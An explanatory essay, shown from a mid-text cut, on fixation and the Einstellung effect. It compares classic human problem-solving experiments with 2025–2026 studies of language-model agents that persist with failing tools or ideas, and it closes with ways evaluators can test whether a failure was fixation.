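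The swinging cord showed people that a cord could move towards them. They still had to think of adding a weight and choose an object for it, but any adult can tie pliers to a cord and catch them, so the hint mostly removed a block. Maier also twirled a weight on a cord in front of people, which helped nobody, even though it seems to reveal more of the solution by showing an object tied to a cord.

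The psychologist Tony McCaffrey used problems whose solutions depend on a feature that people rarely notice. MindBlog's *Innovation relies on the obscure* (2012) describes one in which people have to fasten two heavy steel rings together using a long candle, a match and a small steel cube. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings. But the wick is a string that can tie the rings together, and once people notice this, they easily work out the rest, such as scraping off the wax on the edge of the cube.

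McCaffrey taught people to break each object into its parts and to redescribe any part whose name implies a use. "Wick" suggests burning, while "string" leaves other uses open. In McCaffrey's *Innovation Relies on the Obscure* (2012), people who had learned this "generic-parts technique" solved on average 67% more problems than an untrained group. That means about five solved problems for every three in the untrained group, not that they solved 67% of the problems. The test consisted of eight problems, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?*

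The technique contains no answer to any particular problem, so the people it helped must already have been able to carry out the remaining steps. It's less clear what they lacked before, because the experiment supports saying either that the training removed their functional fixedness or that it taught them the new skill of describing objects without reference to their uses.

### What a break can show

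A break gives people no information about the solution. If they solve more problems after a break than people who try again immediately, something had probably been blocking them.

In experiments published in 1989 and 1991, Smith and Blankenship gave people word puzzles, some with misleading clues, so the researchers knew what the block was and who had it. People who had seen the misleading clues benefited from a break. In the 1989 experiments, the groups that gained most from the break had also forgotten more of the clues, which suggests that the break worked by letting the wrong ideas fade.

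People may also keep thinking about a problem during a break, or come across a useful clue by chance. Experimenters can reduce this risk by filling the break with other demanding work, as Wiley did in the baseball experiment.

In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda linked misleading clues to the setting where people first saw each problem, then retested them in either that setting or a new one. People solved more of the problems they had left unsolved after a delay, and the delay helped more in a new setting. If the original setting reminds people of the wrong idea, time away from the problem may not be enough for them to solve it.

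If a break doesn't help a solver, that is weak evidence that they lack the skill. The wrong idea may return when they go back to the problem, as Wiley suggested of long-standing knowledge. Even if they forget the wrong idea, they still have to find the right one. A break would probably do little for someone working on the nine-dot problem, because they would come back to the same square and the same arithmetic.

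### How much of the solution did the hint contain?

Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, ask why people who are able to solve a problem get stuck on it before they succeed. They propose that people first understand the problem in a way that excludes the solution, and succeed when they change that understanding. But if someone taught them the skill in the meantime, their later success doesn't show that they had it all along.

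A hint that works is evidence of existing skill only if it did not contain the solution, and hints vary widely in how much of the solution they contain. In the nine-dot problem, telling people they may draw outside the square gives away little. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014), in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, tested a series of hints, each giving away more than the last. The smallest suggested a possible route, the next also marked the dot where lines meet, and the largest added the points where they meet on blank paper. People with hints solved the problem more often than people without them, but the largest hint left little to discover.

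Researchers can check whether a hint gives away the answer by trying it on people known to lack the skill. When Bilalić and colleagues removed the familiar mate from the chessboard, none of the weakest players found the short one, so the change had not given the answer away. If those players had found it, the experts' success would have been much weaker evidence of what they could do before the change.

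A solver may have been fixated even if a hint fails to help. The hint may have left the block in place, as Maier's twirling weight did, or removed only one of several blocks. It may also have removed the block but left the solver with too many possibilities to search. Weisberg and Alba's result is therefore good evidence that the square was not the only obstacle in the nine-dot problem, but it does not rule out fixation.

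If a hint fails, an experimenter can give another, but each one reveals more of the solution, so success is weaker evidence of what the person could have done alone. An evaluator who gives hints to a stuck AI agent faces the same trade-off. A break avoids this trade-off because it reveals nothing about the solution, but it helps only if the block fades with time.

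## Do language models show these effects in controlled tests?

Some models keep using a method after it stops working, but the leading models of 2026 do this much less than weaker ones. Several studies that report an Einstellung effect in language models show only that the models do worse on unusual questions.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect. Someone who has learned the water-jar formula can't unlearn it, but an experimenter can create a **fork** by copying a model's run at some point and continuing the copies under different conditions. But the classic puzzles are probably in models' training data, so solving Duncker's candle problem would prove little. Researchers therefore write new tasks or alter old ones.

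### Agents whose tools stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested what agents do when the tools they rely on fail without warning. In the main experiment, a simulated user asked on every turn for help arranging a meeting. The agent had to gather background, find a free time and draft an email. It had fifteen tools for finding a free time, in three groups of five. All took the same inputs and did the same job, but only one group worked at any moment. Calls to the other groups returned only a failure message, and the tools' descriptions didn't show which group was working.

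Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then forked the run into three copies. B kept working in the first, A started working again in the second, and group C, which had never worked before, took over in the third. After 25 more turns, Ye forked each copy again in the same way and ran the new copies for another 25, so every path lasted 90 turns. Each model went through the whole procedure sixteen times.

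The copy in which B keeps working takes the place of Luchins's untrained group, and it has the same history as the other two copies up to the fork. The design also makes a missing skill an unlikely explanation, because an agent that can call a tool from group B can call one from group C if it tries.

| Model | Periods with a single routine | Tasks completed, B keeps working | Tasks completed, C takes over | Set-shifting accuracy | Accuracy with a prompt to switch |
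|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

An agent has a single routine if it calls the same combination of groups on every turn of a 25-turn period after a change. Three of the models did this in at least half of the periods, and they also lost the most when C took over. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, called no working tool on about a third of the turns.

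Ye also checked whether the agents had formed a habit before the fork. Just before it, 12 of the 16 DeepSeek runs and 10 of the 16 Gemini runs were making at least 80% of their calls to group B. When these runs later failed to call a C tool, they went back to B on 100% of those turns for DeepSeek and 93% for Gemini. This is close to what Luchins saw on the extinction problem.

MiMo-V2.5 is a less clear case. Only 2 of its 16 runs had settled on B, and Ye concludes that the model had trouble forming a habit. In one transcript, it had been calling a mixture of A and B. When both failed, it went from three calls to eight, all to A and B, and then drafted an email explaining that no morning times were available. The agent kept using a failing approach, but it seems to have misread the failure messages as information about the calendar, which is a different fault from fixation.

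A DeepSeek transcript raises another doubt. The agent had stayed with group A from the start. After group C took over, the agent called two A tools, noted that they had failed, took a time from a tool for comparing time zones, and drafted the email. It did much the same on the next 24 turns. The test counts these turns as failures because no tool for finding a free time had worked, but the agent may have considered its workaround good enough.

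To test whether the failure message was too vague, Ye repeated part of the experiment with a message saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable. DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better, although there were only four runs with each message. Ye did not try the clearer message on MiMo-V2.5, where it might have helped most.

The results also held with a different scaffold. In four runs with it, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to call a working tool on 72% of turns after the first change and 75% after the second. It recovered only when group A came back.

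### A low score without fixation

GPT-5.5 scored lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro on Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, although it completed far more tasks after C took over. Set-shifting accuracy is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group in each period after a change. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of two periods scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every task.

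GPT-5.5 worked in roughly this way, usually calling a working tool alongside tools from other groups. Even when B kept working, only 52% of its calls went to B, so the low share can't be a reaction to the change. After C took over, it called all three groups on about half of its turns. The extra calls took time and money, but they let the agent detect when a new group started to work. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller sample of six runs and completed 99% of tasks after the change to C.

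Small changes in wording also affected how many tool groups the agents called. In two further sets of tasks, Ye described the same groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. Calling them rivals made the agents use fewer groups in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. On a cloud-storage task, GPT-5.5 went from using all five groups on each turn to about one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also used fewer groups, but it mostly chose one that didn't work, so its score stayed near zero. As with Duncker's full boxes, how the materials were presented changed what the solver tried, although here it didn't change which groups worked.

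### Telling agents to switch

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently, to change groups as soon as one failed, and not to mix groups within a turn. In eight sets of runs with this prompt, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5.

The DeepSeek result is good evidence of fixation. The instruction does not say which group works, yet with it the agent no longer had any turns without a working tool after the working group changed to C. In one transcript it tried B, then A, then C within a single turn, and used only C afterwards. The model could evidently do everything the task needed once it had a rule for when to switch. But the prompt is a much larger hint than Luchins's "Don't be blind", because it describes the ideal strategy for this test.

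GPT-5.5 showed the same rise, but probably mostly because it stopped mixing groups. Without the prompt, it had missed the working group on only 18% of turns after a change to C, and the prompt brought this to zero.

MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly improved with the prompt. MiMo-V2.5 failed to call a C tool in 44% of turns with it and 34% without it. As with the hints in the nine-dot problem, this doesn't show why the models failed. They may have been unable to follow the rule over a long run, or the rule may not have been enough to break the habit. The two models also scored lowest of the four on general benchmarks, so fixation in this test went together with lower capability, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

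### Reversed odds

One failed call was enough to reveal a change in Ye's test, but a single failure means little in reversal learning, another design from psychology. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had models choose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. At first one planet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. Later the odds become even, and then they reverse. Each set of odds lasts at most sixteen rounds and ends sooner if the model finds the better planet.

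The table shows the results for 200 runs per model in which the odds changed in a fixed order, next to human reference data.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old choice after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 19.6 |

Switching less often than people do is not necessarily a fault here, because the better planet still loses one round in five and a player who switches after every loss will often leave it. DeepSeek-V3.2's 19.6 rounds also can't all be mistakes. The odds change at least every sixteen rounds, so the count must have continued into later periods, when the old choice was sometimes the better one again.

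But DeepSeek-V3.2 played badly, winning 84 rounds when tossing a coin would win about 125. Wang and colleagues found that it was also slow to favour the better planet before the odds reversed. Its problem may therefore have been a general failure to learn from losses, which is closer to a missing skill than to a habit built by success. The experiment has no version in which the odds stay the same, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, whereas an agent can usually write out its reasoning before it acts.

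### Sorting cards

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well people adapt when a rule changes. The test-taker matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols, and is told only whether the match was right. After a series of correct matches, the rule changes without notice. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave this test to ten models and changed the rule after five correct matches in a row. A harder version added background colour as a fourth possible rule.

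One measure was how often a model returned to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. In the harder version, with the cards described in words, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini never did this, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did it less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 scored about the same overall as eleven people who took the test. This simple kind of fixation had therefore largely disappeared from the stronger models.

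Two of the weaker models often returned to excluded rules, Qwen3-VL-235B 51% of the time and GLM-4.5V 68%, but probably for different reasons. Qwen3-VL-235B also made errors on 48% of turns after it had found the right rule, so it had probably lost track of the task. GLM-4.5V found its first rule in about seven cards, as quickly as GPT-5, and made no errors once it had found a rule. But it struggled after the rule changed and completed only three of the eight rules, whereas it completed all six in the version without background colour. This looks more like fixation, although adding background colour as a fourth attribute also made each new rule harder to work out.

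The same test shows how a missing skill can look like fixation. When Haznitrama and colleagues presented the cards as pictures instead of text, the share of returns to excluded rules rose from 0% to 35% for o4-mini and from 1% to 42% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rules and feedback were the same, and both models had adapted well with text cards. Most likely, they misread the pictures, so they couldn't make sense of the feedback and went back to old guesses. An agent that keeps returning to a failed idea may likewise be misreading its results.

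### Familiar questions with changed answers

The remaining tests use single questions in which a familiar answer is wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from thirty popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

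Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 85% of the original riddles correctly but only 51% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 81% correctly, compared with 51% of the originals. In about half of the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't needed.

A missing skill is an unlikely explanation, since any of these models can count three days forward from Friday. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. When a model could recite a riddle more closely, it was more likely to answer the original correctly and less likely to answer the altered version correctly, as an Einstellung effect predicts.

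This result has two limits. None of the models used a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, though Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided the trap without one. The models also answered only once, so the test shows that they often give a familiar answer first, but not whether they would keep to it after learning it was wrong, as a fixated agent does.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Luchins's design. It used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the two sevens, and 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where there is no such shortcut. If models form mental sets, seeing problems without the shortcut first should make them miss it later or take more steps.

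None of the three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, showed this effect. The number of steps stayed the same, and accuracy on the shortcut problems rose in four of six comparisons and fell in one. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models took three steps instead of one, whether or not they had seen the longer problems. The prompt therefore explains the extra steps, which the paper reports as signs of mental sets.

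The accuracy figures are unreliable because there were only six problems of each kind, and the printed answer key is wrong for three of the twelve. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, it gives 15 instead of 19. Under that key, a model that solved every problem correctly would score four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the others, which is exactly what GPT-4o scored with step-by-step reasoning.

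*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions designed to trigger the Einstellung effect. One question describes a patient on blood-thinning drugs, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but also states that the patient has no brain. Others tempt the reader to begin treatment when the right choice is to ask for more information. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models available in December 2024 scored between 48% and 52%, and most of the others scored lower.

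The test can't show fixation because it has no second version of each question without the misleading cue. Kim and colleagues compared the results with an ordinary set of clinical questions, on which the models did much better, but those questions differ in many other ways. They also tried to rule out missing knowledge by keeping only questions that at least two of three physicians considered fair for a new medical graduate. Some errors still look like missing knowledge. For example, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

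Most of the physicians missed each of 20 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine of those 20 correctly. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet established that mARC-QA measures the Einstellung effect, and so far it shows lower accuracy on unusual cases.

### Red herrings, then and now

The best-known early study, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), tested models on puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort sixteen words into four groups of four, and the writers include red herrings, words that seem to belong together but don't. GPT-4 solved at most 7 of 494 puzzles, while the contestants solved 285.

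Alavi Naeini and colleagues also made two easier versions. In one, they swapped groups between puzzles at random, which broke up many of the deliberate red herrings. GPT-4 solved up to 68 of these. In the other, they built groups of related words from a dictionary database, with no red herrings, and GPT-4 solved up to 471.

The rise from 7 to 68 suggests that red herrings did some harm. But GPT-4 still failed 86% of the puzzles with the swapped groups, so something else must explain most of its failures. Many puzzles required detailed knowledge of British culture, and some of GPT-4's answers used words that weren't in the puzzle. The version without red herrings also removed the need for cultural knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the final improvement came from removing the red herrings, and the paper's title claims more than the experiment supports.

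Newer models do far better on word puzzles in general. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 75% on the 255 puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) and 84% to 86% on those involving wordplay, riddles or rhyme. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-4o scored 57.5% at best, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% without reasoning and 87.5% with the most reasoning allowed. Picture puzzles may still be harder for models. In *CREATE* (2026), at least one person solved 26 of 80 puzzles that all eleven models missed when given no examples.

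These scores show that the models have become more skilled, but none of the three tests compares a puzzle with and without a misleading cue. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) comes closer by adding irrelevant clues to logic puzzles. Adding one irrelevant clue usually lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, an early reasoning model, very slightly, and for most puzzle sizes the difference could have been due to chance. But an irrelevant clue is less misleading than a wrong answer that looks right, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would do on an *Only Connect* puzzle.

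On newer puzzles in the same sixteen-word format, some models did almost the opposite of fixating. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes models that often wrote extremely long answers with reasoning mode off, listing every common category the words might belong to.

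## Why would an agent keep pursuing an approach that is failing?

Ye found that some agents keep calling tools that no longer work, but the experiment was not designed to explain why. Some proposed explanations attribute this to the **context**, the text a model reads before each step, which includes its own earlier messages and actions. Others attribute it to preferences the model acquired in training. The difference matters because restarting a run removes the old context but does not change the training.

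### Errors that lead to more errors

Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. If the text so far contains mistakes, another mistake may be a likely continuation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this **self-conditioning** in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They tested it with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and added that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts.

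Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, possibly just because the context was getting longer. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old mistakes did not automatically produce new ones. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they did worse when it had more, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning.

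Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely text, or because they did not refer back to their old answers when they reasoned. Showing models only the most recent turns also helped, but only because the task requires nothing except the last total. Prompting models to check earlier answers did not solve the problem. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context space, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

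Adding numbers involves no choice of approach, so this experiment shows how slips multiply but not how an agent gets stuck on an idea. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed agent runs, and estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough because they rely on other researchers' notes on each failure and include broad categories such as overly long plans.

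### Getting lost in conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses two to melting every fifteen minutes. Models often guessed the missing details, proposed a complete solution too early, and then relied on it too heavily when the real details arrived.

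Fifteen models scored on average 39% lower in these conversations than when they received the whole instruction at once. To find out whether they had become less able or only less consistent, Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times, scored each from 0 to 100, and calculated two measures from the scores S:

- aptitude = 90th percentile of S
- unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

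A model that solves a programming task in all ten conversations has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the task in only five, both scores are 100. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could still solve most of the tasks but did so much less dependably. The choice of measure favours this conclusion, because aptitude is much like pass@k in that a few successes are enough for a high score. On a task graded only right or wrong, two successes in ten give an aptitude of 100.

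One comparison clearly shows the harm done by the old conversation. GPT-4o scored 91% when it received all the pieces as a single list in a new conversation, but 77% when the same list came at the end of a split conversation that also contained its earlier attempts. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to start again with everything in one message. Making the models' output less random was not a good substitute, because the gap between good and bad conversations stayed at around 30 points even at the least random setting.

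The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost as badly as the others, which seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A model adding numbers can ignore everything except the last total, while here it has to use the earlier conversation and separate the user's facts from its own guesses. The reasoning models' answers were also 33% longer, and longer answers tended to contain more guesses. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may recover better.

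### Sticking to earlier reasoning, good or bad

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models stay close to their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound, and calls this **contextual inertia**. In the conversations it studied, the user either revealed facts gradually or gave wrong figures and then corrected them. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found that most final answers closely resembled the previous answer, about as strongly in conversations that ended badly as in those that ended well. It also traced between 70% and 90% of the errors to earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last one. Chen and colleagues chose problems that the models usually solved when they got all the correct information at once, so a missing skill is unlikely to explain the errors.

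They then trained the models to give the answers they would have given with all the information in one message. This raised a small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on gradually revealed maths problems from 64% to 86%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 80%, so practice in such conversations may account for much of the gain. After the special training, models still stayed close to good earlier answers but less close to bad ones. Training can therefore reduce contextual inertia, at least in the small open models they used.

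*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in agents. In identical situations, an agent with a longer history imitates its earlier behaviour more strongly. The paper attributes this to models' useful ability to learn from examples in their prompt, because an agent's own past replies look like examples to follow. The models' internal attention also concentrates on their previous replies, but as with the chess players' eye movements, that pattern may not cause the behaviour it accompanies.

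### Drifting off the usual path

An agent may also go wrong gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks included editing files and managing online calendars. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Comparing those runs holds the model's skill and the task's difficulty constant.

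For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. Lee then scored how closely each run matched the list by dividing the number of tools they shared by the number that appeared in either. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed ones. After an agent called a tool outside the list, the chance that its next call would also be outside the list rose by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. Lee could not detect a difference between successful and failed runs in the first half of the runs, which is evidence against the idea that failure comes from a single wrong turn at the start.

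Lee concludes that each departure makes the next more likely, but part of this has a simpler explanation. A detour often takes several calls, so unusual calls would come in clusters even if the agent knew what it was doing. They clustered almost as strongly in the successful runs (20.7 points) as in the failed ones (24.7 points). The measure is also based only on tool names, so it would not detect the library agent's mistake of using the right editor and tests on the wrong function.

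Lee estimates that if the third of runs furthest from the usual path were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this rather than testing it in an experiment, assuming that the new runs would follow the path as closely as successful runs do. About 49% of all runs in these mixed combinations succeeded, so an ordinary restart might achieve only half the gain.

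In another 65% of combinations, all three runs failed. Lee takes consistent failure as a sign of missing skill. But in about a quarter of these combinations, the three runs used nearly the same tools. A trained preference for the wrong approach would also produce this pattern.

### When a guess becomes a fact

*Let It Go*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes **narrative lock-in**, in which an agent mistakes a fluent and consistent explanation for the truth. The library agent might write at action 20 that the rounding function causes the error. At action 100, it would read this guess as a finding and take each failed test to mean only that it has not yet found the right fix for that function.

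According to the paper, corrections from the user, a second model acting as critic, and instructions to reflect often fail because they may start from the same false premise as the agent. The proposed remedy is supervision from outside the agent. One component logs what the agent did, another records the state of the task, and a third compares the agent's claims with the evidence and steps in when they disagree. In preliminary experiments with four models and eight kinds of task, narrative lock-in was reproducible, and the supervision helped agents recover.

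If this explanation is right, starting a new conversation is not enough to get the agent unstuck when its notes or the scaffold's summary repeat the false explanation. A run that starts with the old notes should get stuck again and do worse than one that starts without them.

### Exploring too little, or using too little of what is known

An agent explores when it gathers information about options it has not tried, and exploits when it acts on what it already knows. An agent that explores too little can look fixated, and one that exploits too little can look under-committed. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure both errors from an agent's actions alone.

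Their agents move one cell at a time across a grid they cannot see in full. Some cells contain tasks, and the agent must complete certain tasks before others. The tasks have meaningless names, so knowledge from training doesn't help. A useful destination is either a cell next to the explored area that the agent has not visited, or a task that it has found and can now complete. What the agent should do depends on which destinations are available:

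| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| No task is ready | Explore |
| The final task is ready | Exploit |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells are available | Exploit |
| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells are available | Either |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a score for the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

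S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the route, e is the number of times the agent crosses a link between cells after its first two crossings of that link, and n is the number of times it visits a cell after its first two visits to that cell. When there are several destinations, a move that increases S is an error unless it enters a new cell or completes a task, even if it brings the agent closer to one of the destinations. An error counts against exploration, exploitation or both, depending on what the agent should have been doing. The exploration error rate is the number of exploration errors divided by the number of steps that called for exploration, and the exploitation error rate is calculated the same way.

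Across thirteen models, exploration error strongly predicted success (R² = 0.947, where 1 is a perfect fit), while exploitation error barely predicted it (R² = 0.006). The experiment's design makes the link with exploration likely, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, although Opus tended to head straight for known goals while Gemini kept exploring on the way.

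GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93% when the scaffold gave it an organised record of what it had found, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Much of its apparent reluctance to explore therefore probably came from poor record-keeping, which is closer to missing resources than to fixation. One sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration also helped.

An agent may also repeat itself because it has no alternative in mind, which can look like fixation but is a different problem from being unable to let go of the first idea. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five models choose which candidates to measure in a simulated laboratory with noisy results. Three spent most of their budget retesting the same candidates. These models had run short of new ideas, and a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition. On real protein data, the list also helped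 two of the models make much better final choices.

Other experiments show something closer to premature commitment. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searching for the highest point on a hidden landscape often settled on a lower peak early and spent most of their remaining budget around it. Simple search rules did better. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times between two partners, one better than the other. They usually settled on one partner within a few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one. Because the choice varied between runs, restarting would lead some of the agents that settled on the worse partner to choose the better one.

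Restarts cannot undo a preference that comes from training. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an environment models discovered when they had no task to complete. Training the small model Qwen3-4B with rewards for completing tasks reduced the share of important places, objects and states it found from 28.5% to 18.8%.

### Misjudging how hard an approach will be

An agent may also persist because it cannot tell how much more work an approach needs. Suppose the library agent is 70% confident that rounding is the cause. If each change it tries would fix a rounding bug half the time, three failures should reduce its confidence to 23%:

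0.7 × 0.5³ ÷ (0.7 × 0.5³ + 0.3) ≈ 0.23

If it instead believes that rounding bugs are hard and each change has only a 5% chance of working, three failures reduce its confidence to 67%, and ten failures to 58%. Given that mistaken estimate, continuing makes sense.

For this reason, Deng and colleagues built difficulty estimates into a scaffold for penetration testing, but there is little direct evidence for the explanation. The closest evidence in the work on self-conditioning is a category of failed runs in which agents misjudged their progress from their own earlier output, and Sinha and colleagues give no separate figure for it. The explanation makes the unusual prediction that a restart would leave the bad estimate in place and erase the record of failed attempts that might eventually have corrected it.

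### How the predictions differ

The table compares a fresh run with a milder step, in which the scaffold deletes earlier messages but keeps work such as edited files. Many entries are inferences from the experiments above, not results.

| Explanation | Fresh run | Earlier messages deleted, work kept | Prompt to reconsider | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning and contextual inertia | Helps | Helps | Helps little | Size alone doesn't help; reasoning and training can |
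| Gradual drift | Helps if the model sometimes succeeds | Helps unless the work itself has gone astray | More useful during the run than at the start | Helps only partly |
| Narrative lock-in | Helps if the old notes go too | Helps if the old notes go too | Often fails | Unclear |
| Too little exploration | Helps if the first choice varies between runs | Can hurt, by removing the record of what the agent tried | Helps some models | Helps |
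| Misjudged difficulty | Gives another chance but keeps the bad estimate | Can hurt, by removing the record of failures | Helps if it supplies a better estimate or a limit | Helps if its estimates are better |

Deleting the earlier messages is the most informative of these steps because it should help under some explanations and hurt under others. Replacing those messages with an accurate list of what the agent tried could help under any of the explanations, so it is a good fix, but its success would reveal little about the cause.

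### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Human Einstellung is most similar to the habits that Ye observed and to narrative lock-in, which resembles the chess players' self-reinforcing cycle. Self-conditioning is less similar because it comes from errors rather than success. Practice also made Crooks and McNeil's students faster at the routine problems, while the models in the adding task became less accurate as they went on.

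People and models differ more after a break. People remember some of what they tried, so they may be drawn back to the old idea, but they also know that it failed. A restarted model keeps the same trained preferences but has no memory of its failed idea unless the scaffold passes on notes. It can therefore escape a mistake that began with a chance event in the old run, or choose the same dead end again without knowing that it failed before. The distinction Wiley suggested in people, between recent wrong ideas and long-standing ones, is therefore much sharper in a model.

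## How can an evaluator test whether a failure was fixation?

A transcript can show that an agent kept pursuing a failing approach. To find out whether the agent could have carried out a working one, the evaluator has to change something and see whether it succeeds in new runs.

The table lists the tests roughly from least to most effort. A clear result from an early test can make the later ones unnecessary. The examples use the library agent, which spent 200 actions on a rounding function when the real cause was the clock change.

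| Test | What the evaluator does | Result that points to fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Gives the model each step of a known solution in a new conversation | The model can do every step |
| Restart | Replaces one run of 200 actions with five runs of 40 | The five short runs succeed more often between them |
| Fork | Copies the stuck run and sends each copy a different message | A request to reconsider is enough |
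| Graded hints | Reveals a little more of the solution each time | The stuck run needs a bigger hint than a fresh run does |
| New scaffold | Supplies whatever tool, output or memory was missing | The agent still gets stuck |

### Reading the transcript first

Before running the agent again, an evaluator can use software to look for the error in the failed run. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program and tests it on 170 failed runs, which included customer-service tasks and repairs to cloud services. The program uses the tool descriptions, any policy documents and the run itself to write rules that the run should obey. One rule might be that the number of T-shirt options the agent reports must match the number the tool returned. The program then checks each step against the rules. Finally, a language model uses the violations to pick the first error the agent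 never recovered from and assigns it to one of nine categories.

At its best settings, AgentRx picked the same step as the human annotators in 36% to 83% of runs, depending on the kind of task, and the same category in 46% to 66%. A cheaper version costs about 18 cents per transcript, while the annotators needed more than 20 minutes for each.

None of the nine categories covers persistence with a failing approach. The library agent breaks no obvious rule when it edits the rounding function for the fiftieth time, because the edit is valid and the agent reads the test results correctly. It also never reaches a point where it can't recover, since it could still turn to the dates even at action 150.

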